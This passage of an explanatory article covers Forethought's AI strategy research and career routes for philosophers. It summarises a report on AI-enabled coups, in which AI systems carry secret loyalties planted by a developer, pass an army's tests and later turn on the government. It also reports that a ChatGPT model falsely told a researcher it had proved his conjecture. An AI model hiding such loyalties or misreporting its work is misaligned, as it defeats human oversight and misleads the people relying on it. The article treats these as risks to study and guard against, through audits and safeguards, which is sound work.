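Forethought's best-known practical idea is about who would control such powerful systems. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let someone seize power without the many people this normally takes. Soldiers normally have to obey and officials have to keep the state running, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse.

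A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone in charge of developing AI could also secretly make the systems loyal to them. An army might test its robots, find nothing wrong and deploy them, and the robots could then turn on the government when the developer chose. Or a few insiders at an AI company or in government could keep the most capable systems for themselves, and use their advantage in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

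The proposed safeguards are meant to block these routes. Companies would set rules against using AI to seize power and enforce them even against their own executives. They would also audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties, so that no small group had exclusive access. Governments would set legal limits on their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies, and buy AI for critical systems from independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty couldn't affect every system.

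Some of these measures work against each other. Closer government supervision makes it harder for a company's leaders to seize power, but easier for a president who controls the supervisors. Sharing powerful models more widely weakens the insiders' advantage, but gives more people the chance to misuse them. The report shows convincingly how a coup could happen, which is much easier to show than how likely one is. Secret loyalties are the easiest part to investigate, because researchers can plant one in a model and test whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it.

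Torges has since taken up this work. Forethought says he is developing policy proposals and ways to audit for secret loyalties, and trying to make sure that security work protects AI systems from tampering as well as theft. In November 2026 Forethought published his *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which explains how one person or a small group could use unchecked control of AI to take over.

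### How much influence has it had?

The clearest sign that the idea has spread is that 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration second on its list of the world's most pressing problems. The ranking and the links to Forethought's papers are public. Forethought also says 80,000 Hours told it that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on the new ranking. This is good evidence that the work mattered to people choosing careers, but 80,000 Hours is not a fully independent source, because MacAskill co-founded it.

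The claim that Forethought has influenced AI companies has some outside support. Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview Philanthropy wrote in a testimonial that the team was already "influencing how AI labs think about risks like AI-enabled coups". However, Longview recommends Forethought to donors, and he named no company or decision. Forethought claims near the top of its fundraising page that the research has "fed into AI companies' plans", but the detailed list of achievements includes only advice to staff at such companies, which may not have changed any plans.

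The claim about the venture fund varies in the same way. Forethought first says its research "helped to catalyze" a fund, and further down says it "led to the creation of" the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The first wording would be true if the research was one of several things that persuaded Ralston, while the second suggests that the fund wouldn't exist without it. Forethought gives no statement from Ralston that would settle this. It also gives no outside confirmation that its research on AI tools for reducing catastrophic risks informed a call for fellows by the Future of Life Foundation.

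Forethought's researchers have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 people wrote with backing from 33 countries and intergovernmental bodies. With so many contributors, taking part is a sign of professional standing more than of influence on the conclusions. Audience figures are even weaker evidence of influence. MacAskill's interview with 80,000 Hours had 140,000 views on YouTube, but nobody knows how many viewers did anything differently as a result.

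Even if all these claims were confirmed, they wouldn't show that the ideas are correct. An idea can spread because it is vivid or because its readers already share its assumptions, and Forethought's readers often do. Carlsmith, who praised the coup report in another testimonial, is a regular collaborator and now works at Anthropic. Nanda, who also provided a testimonial, works at Google DeepMind and has given Forethought money. Both work for AI companies, whose power is one of Forethought's subjects. They know the subject and may well be right about the research, but their approval can't replace a review by someone with no ties to the team.

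### What critics dispute

The most basic disagreement is about whether AI will change society as quickly as Forethought expects. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who helped develop the view of AI as a normal technology, thinks that handing tasks to AI doesn't automate a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress. He was responding to a chart from Anthropic, not to Forethought, but his argument is directly relevant to Davidson's model.

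His main precedent is software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers. They release products only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas.

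If Narayanan is right, the value of r hardly matters, because the model starts at the point where research needs no human labour, and that point would never come. The METR estimate is some evidence against him, since it concerns the pace of AI progress and not just the amount of code. He could answer that a company's score on an index of tests isn't the same as real progress, which people can often recognise only in hindsight. A better test would be whether the human share of the work keeps shrinking or levels off at something AI can't do.

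Narayanan disagrees less with Davidson and Eth about policy. He thinks regulating closed loops, in which AI improves itself with no human involved, is more important and practical than regulating how much computing power a model uses. Davidson and Eth likewise wanted companies to watch for early signs of an intelligence explosion and to have strong safeguards before automating AI research.

Some of Forethought's own staff also miss the feedback that experiments would give them. In the case of the software model, Davidson revised his views when METR produced new data, but no comparable data will arrive for most of the questions that Forethought studies. The experiments on risk-averse AI are an exception. Where such evidence is missing, the complaint that the team's views are too similar is more worrying.

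Staff have also noticed a tendency to default to welfare-based ethics, which judges outcomes by how well the lives of people and other beings go. Someone who puts more weight on rights, duties or religious obligations might choose different problems to work on. This matters little for the coup research, because people of many moral outlooks have reason to prevent a coup, but more for *Better Futures*, which measures the value of entire futures on one scale.

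## How can a philosopher enter this work?

Very few people do this work full-time. *Macrostrategy research*, an April 2026 career review from 80,000 Hours, estimates that "probably only dozens" do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI, which fits Vaintrob's guess of 50. Around 2022, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reported one expert's estimate that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on big-picture AI strategy across all organisations. The field has probably grown since then, although the 2022 and 2026 estimates don't count quite the same thing.

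80,000 Hours thinks this could easily be a top option for someone suited to it, partly because so few people do it and partly because earlier research of this kind had results. For example, Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman wrote about the moral status of digital minds when hardly anyone else took the subject seriously, and Anthropic now works on AI welfare. But 80,000 Hours chose these successes with hindsight, and it describes a much worse case, from before the field existed, in a footnote. Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968) wrongly predicted imminent global famine. Governments acted on the fear of overpopulation, and many Indian states required people to be sterilised to get water or ration cards.

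The work suits people who can tell which questions matter, reach a reasonable view on a messy one, and keep going without much guidance. They also need to write well and understand AI. The work is a bad choice for anyone who needs to be able to test their conclusions against reality. Philosophers are used to questions that nobody can settle by experiment, but in philosophy they can often stop once they have shown that an argument fails. In AI strategy, someone still has to judge how likely the conclusion is and what to do about it.

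Only academic posts require a PhD. BlueDot Impact's impression was that fewer than half of AI strategy researchers had one, though employers valued a record of research, which a doctorate can provide. 80,000 Hours warns that jobs are scarce, employers are very selective, and abstract findings may never reach anyone with power. It suggests considering a job in AI governance or technical safety first, where feedback is better.

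### What Forethought asks for and pays

Forethought recruited at two levels in autumn 2025. It wanted senior research fellows to lead their own line of research, perhaps with a small team, and expected them to have produced original work on poorly understood subjects. Research fellows would start by working with senior colleagues and spend 20–50% of their time on their own directions. They needed a record of "getting obsessed with a project" and doing it well, but the project didn't have to be research.

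In the UK, senior fellows would normally earn £130,000–150,000 and research fellows £80,000–105,000. Even the lower range is well above what most UK philosophy lecturers earn. Forethought also offered visits of 3–12 months at either level, for example during an academic sabbatical. A visit is probably the best way in for philosophers with a permanent post, because they can keep it.

That round closed on 2 November 2025. In August 2026, Forethought was advertising an operations job that closed on the 16th. It was also inviting expressions of interest through two forms with no deadline, one general and one for work on extreme power concentration. The general form is worth filling in. Forethought looks through the submissions from time to time, but its *Expression of interest* warns that "by default we will not get back to you".

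Vaintrob told Forethought applicants that they needed no particular credentials, but had to be able to notice when they were confused and keep thinking without freezing. They should also be willing to try out a way of thinking and then drop it. Staff have acknowledged that some people would find the team's open disagreement stressful.

Forethought doesn't train new researchers in a fixed set of skills the way a doctoral programme might. One staff member said he had time to learn and that senior colleagues had taught him a lot informally. Another, who had spent a couple of years doing AI governance research independently, thought their work had improved a great deal at Forethought, partly because they no longer had to look for the next project. This supports 80,000 Hours' view that working alone is usually less effective.

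A philosopher who mainly wants journal publications would probably be unhappy at Forethought. One colleague thought that continental philosophers and mainstream academics focused on publishing would likely be poor fits. The same colleague was keen to hire someone who doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion at all, which would help with the staff's worry that they think too much alike.

### Other places to work

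AI companies now employ some well-known philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. There are probably others. In July 2026, Harvey Lederman announced he was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". AI character means the stable dispositions and values an AI system shows in its behaviour.

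Much of the work at Anthropic concerns Claude's constitution, a document of about 23,000 words that sets out how the company's AI model should behave. Askell oversees it, according to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*. DeepMind's philosophers cover subjects from political philosophy to animal cognition, and one runs workshops that help engineers turn ethical concerns into product changes. There is also part-time work that involves no programming. Samuel Elgin, commenting on the Daily Nous list, described giving an AI system a moral dilemma, pressing it on the weak points in its answer, and reporting to the company on how well it had reasoned.

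Philosophers at AI companies can publish, but with more constraints than professors have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained his move and his views on safety researchers working at such companies. Before publishing the essay, he showed it to communications staff at both employers, and he said he was speaking only for himself. He doesn't say that anyone asked for changes, and readers can't know what other employees decided not to write.

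Nonprofits have no product to sell, so they have less reason to discourage criticism of AI companies, although they still depend on donors. Eleos AI studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or deserve moral consideration. The philosopher Robert Long runs it, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin works there on AI consciousness and agency. This work is close to academic philosophy of mind, but applying a theory of consciousness to a language model requires understanding how the model works.

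Policy institutes want research that officials can use. At RAND, an American institute that does much of its work for government, Beba Cibralic works on AI governance and safety and Ben Boudreaux on AI and cybersecurity. Both have philosophy doctorates. GovAI advertised for research fellows in summer 2026 to set and carry out a research agenda, supervise junior researchers, and write academic papers, policy memos, reports or blog posts. It offered two-year contracts, with possible renewal, and welcomed people from many backgrounds. Someone who likes choosing research questions but wants an audience of policymakers might prefer this fellowship to working at Forethought.

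Philosophers have the most freedom to disagree at a university, where no employer has to approve a paper before it is published. 80,000 Hours thinks philosophy is probably the easiest academic discipline in which to do macrostrategy, because a philosophy PhD tends to be flexible about topics. But it is hard to find a supervisor who will take an unusual project seriously, and academics get less feedback and fewer policy contacts than researchers at a specialised institute.

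Short programmes let people try the work before changing jobs:

- MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety research, has had a stream run by Forethought. MATS listed topics such as space governance and whether people could pay misaligned AI to help them, with Moorhouse and Taylor among the mentors.
- GovAI runs two three-month fellowships a year in London, as GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* explains.
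- AIDE Summer, a nine-week programme, teaches the philosophy of AI and computation to graduate students in ethics and philosophy of science. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* presents it as a way to learn the skills that AI companies want.

A doctoral student who knows little about AI would probably get the most from AIDE. The MATS stream is a better test of whether someone would like working at Forethought.

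### Reasons to hesitate

Companies might hire philosophers mainly to look responsible. Critics call this "ethics-washing", and The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports a fear that philosophical research is becoming part of company marketing. A philosopher with complete freedom inside a company still works for people who answer to investors.

But at least some of the philosophers' work affects the product, so they are not there only for show. In comments published by the University of Dundee, a critic of Claude's constitution accepts that Anthropic uses it in training, so it changes how the model behaves. The critic also points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much difference the constitution makes, and that nothing outside the company obliges it to keep its principles. The philosophers' influence therefore lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

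Money also makes it harder to be independent. Carlsmith helps decide how Claude should behave, and a reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable owning shares in a company he might conclude was acting unsafely. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so he could afford to leave or lose value on the shares, but he admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. Before accepting such a job, a philosopher should ask whether they can decline shares, who reviews outside writing, and when a philosopher's objection last changed a decision.

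There are also fewer posts than the publicity suggests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had "just hired a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). Meyer's *First the revenge of the trades, now the humanities are laughing*, a blog post about a New York Times feature, puts the number at half a dozen or more each at Anthropic and DeepMind. That is a lot for a technology company but far fewer than the number of people who finish philosophy doctorates each year.

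Meyer also reports that the philosopher David Chalmers said demand for philosophers with AI training exceeds supply. But a student about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance complained on Daily Nous that most company jobs required hands-on programming. Both could be right if the shortage is of philosophers who can also run experiments. Forethought asks for strong quantitative reasoning instead, and 80,000 Hours treats it as helpful but not always essential. A philosopher who can't program would do better to look at Forethought or a policy institute first, or to learn enough programming to test a claim on a language model.

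Leaving academia can be hard to reverse, because a report on Forethought's website may count for little with a hiring committee that wants journal articles. Several philosophers have avoided leaving all at once. Levinstein, an associate professor at Illinois, worked at Anthropic while on leave before deciding to move there permanently (Leiter 2026, *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*). Lederman has been on leave from the University of Texas while teaching at New York University, and says he will continue to teach. David Kinney was a visiting researcher at Google for over a year while holding posts at Yale and then Washington University.

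Some people return to academia, as Pak-Hang Wong did after a period in industry. But most of these examples are people with established careers. A new PhD who spends three years on unpublished strategy memos would be in a much weaker position, and should try to turn at least some of the work into journal articles.

### Will AI do the work instead?

A philosopher thinking of retraining also has to consider how long conceptual research will need people. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said AI was already extremely useful in the more formal parts of analytic philosophy. He had been working on a theory for comparing populations, in which extra lives add less value the more they resemble existing lives. He had the main idea but not the mathematics to state it in the form he wanted. ChatGPT's most expensive model at the time, 5.2 Pro, supplied the mathematics. He spent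 $1,000 on it in one month, and it once ran for 70 minutes on a single question.

It also made mistakes that only someone who knew the subject would catch. It might define a term one way on page three and another way on page eight. It gave MacAskill's collaborator Christian Tarsney a false report that it had proved his conjecture. When asked for objections to a view, it produced about twenty, most of them worthless and one very good. MacAskill still thought that philosophers who do more formal work could become two to four times as productive.

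MacAskill found AI much less useful for macrostrategy than for population ethics. It was good at supplying facts from unfamiliar sciences and generating examples, but poor at original insight and at drafting precise principles for how an AI should behave. He compared its strategic thinking to that of a management consultant or a high school essay. He thought the difference arose because population ethics has well-defined problems and a large literature, while macrostrategy often has neither. MacAskill answered "Six months" when the interviewer suggested that his job was safe for another year.

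When those six months ended in August 2026, Forethought was still inviting researchers to get in touch. That is only weak evidence that people remain necessary, since researchers' work may have changed a good deal under the same job title. Models have also improved a lot since February, so the mistakes MacAskill described may now be rare. His explanation could still hold, because improving the models doesn't supply the missing literature.

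Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, worries that AI will stay weak in these areas. He expects that AI systems will by default be too poor at philosophy to guide people safely through the arrival of more powerful systems (Dai 2026, *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*). A proof-checker can show at once that a model's proof has failed, but nothing comparable exists for a theory of ethics or a plan for the next fifty years, so trainers have to rely on human judgement, which is often bad. Dai thinks strategy may be easier to train than philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and AI companies already train models to make smaller plans.

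More arguments from AI wouldn't necessarily help. In comments on the EA Forum, Dai pointed out that philosophers who have read the same literature still reach opposite conclusions. AI could add objections and replies faster than anyone could read them, and people would then be tempted to let it decide.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, written during a visit to Forethought. The essay ranks current AI below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. One of its proposals is that philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, use the grades to train better ones, and then let each generation grade the next. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. That is plausible for one or two steps, but Dai's point about disagreement suggests that the graders might be rewarding whatever they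 already find persuasive. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse also doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

Even Bentham's Bulldog's plan needs human philosophers at the start, so on either view there is useful work for them in the next few years. Dai thinks they should spend that time making neglected problems clear to AI researchers and decision-makers, because solving the problems directly would take too long. Nobody knows whether there will be useful work for philosophers after that. If the timeline that Forethought's founders gave at launch is right, someone who starts a PhD in 2027 mainly to enter this field might finish just as the field stops needing new people. A fellowship, a sabbatical, or a PhD that the student would want to do anyway is safer.

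### A trial that takes about three months

A philosopher can start by criticising one published argument. 80,000 Hours suggests first spending 10 or 20 hours on a single research question. That is enough time to learn whether the work is interesting, and it can fit around a teaching job.

A philosopher can best start with an argument that someone might act on and that has a premise the philosopher is qualified to judge. For example, a specialist in moral uncertainty could examine MacAskill's claim that improving the future is about as important as surviving to see it. That claim depends on comparing value across moral views, so the specialist could test whether it holds under each of the main methods of comparison. If it does, the result is still worth publishing as support for the claim.

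Dai's 2019 list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, includes other topics, such as how an AI should combine the preferences of several users, or what unstated assumptions a safety proposal makes about the nature of morality. One reader responded with a list that hardly overlapped with Dai's. Newcomers can't count on agreement about which questions matter, so they should write a paragraph explaining why their question does.

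By the end of the first month, the philosopher should have a draft of about 2,000 words. It should state the original argument in terms its authors would accept, then say which premise fails and how much the conclusion changes. The philosopher should write this draft without AI and use AI afterwards to look for objections. A reader of Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) credits the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel with a good point about the value of finding one's own words, however clumsy. Writing without AI also matters because an employer will want to know how the applicant thinks.

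The second month is for getting comments on the essay. BlueDot Impact's old advice, still sensible, is to approach fairly junior researchers as well as famous ones, ask a specific question, and send a one-page summary before the whole essay. A message to the authors might ask only whether the summary of their argument is right and whether they think the objection changes their conclusion. If nobody answers, the philosopher can post the essay on the EA Forum or LessWrong and ask for replies there.

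In the third month the philosopher revises the essay, says what the comments changed, and sends it with applications. Someone with a permanent post could ask Forethought about a visit, and a graduate student could apply to MATS or GovAI. Applying to several places at once makes sense because most take few people and Forethought may not reply.
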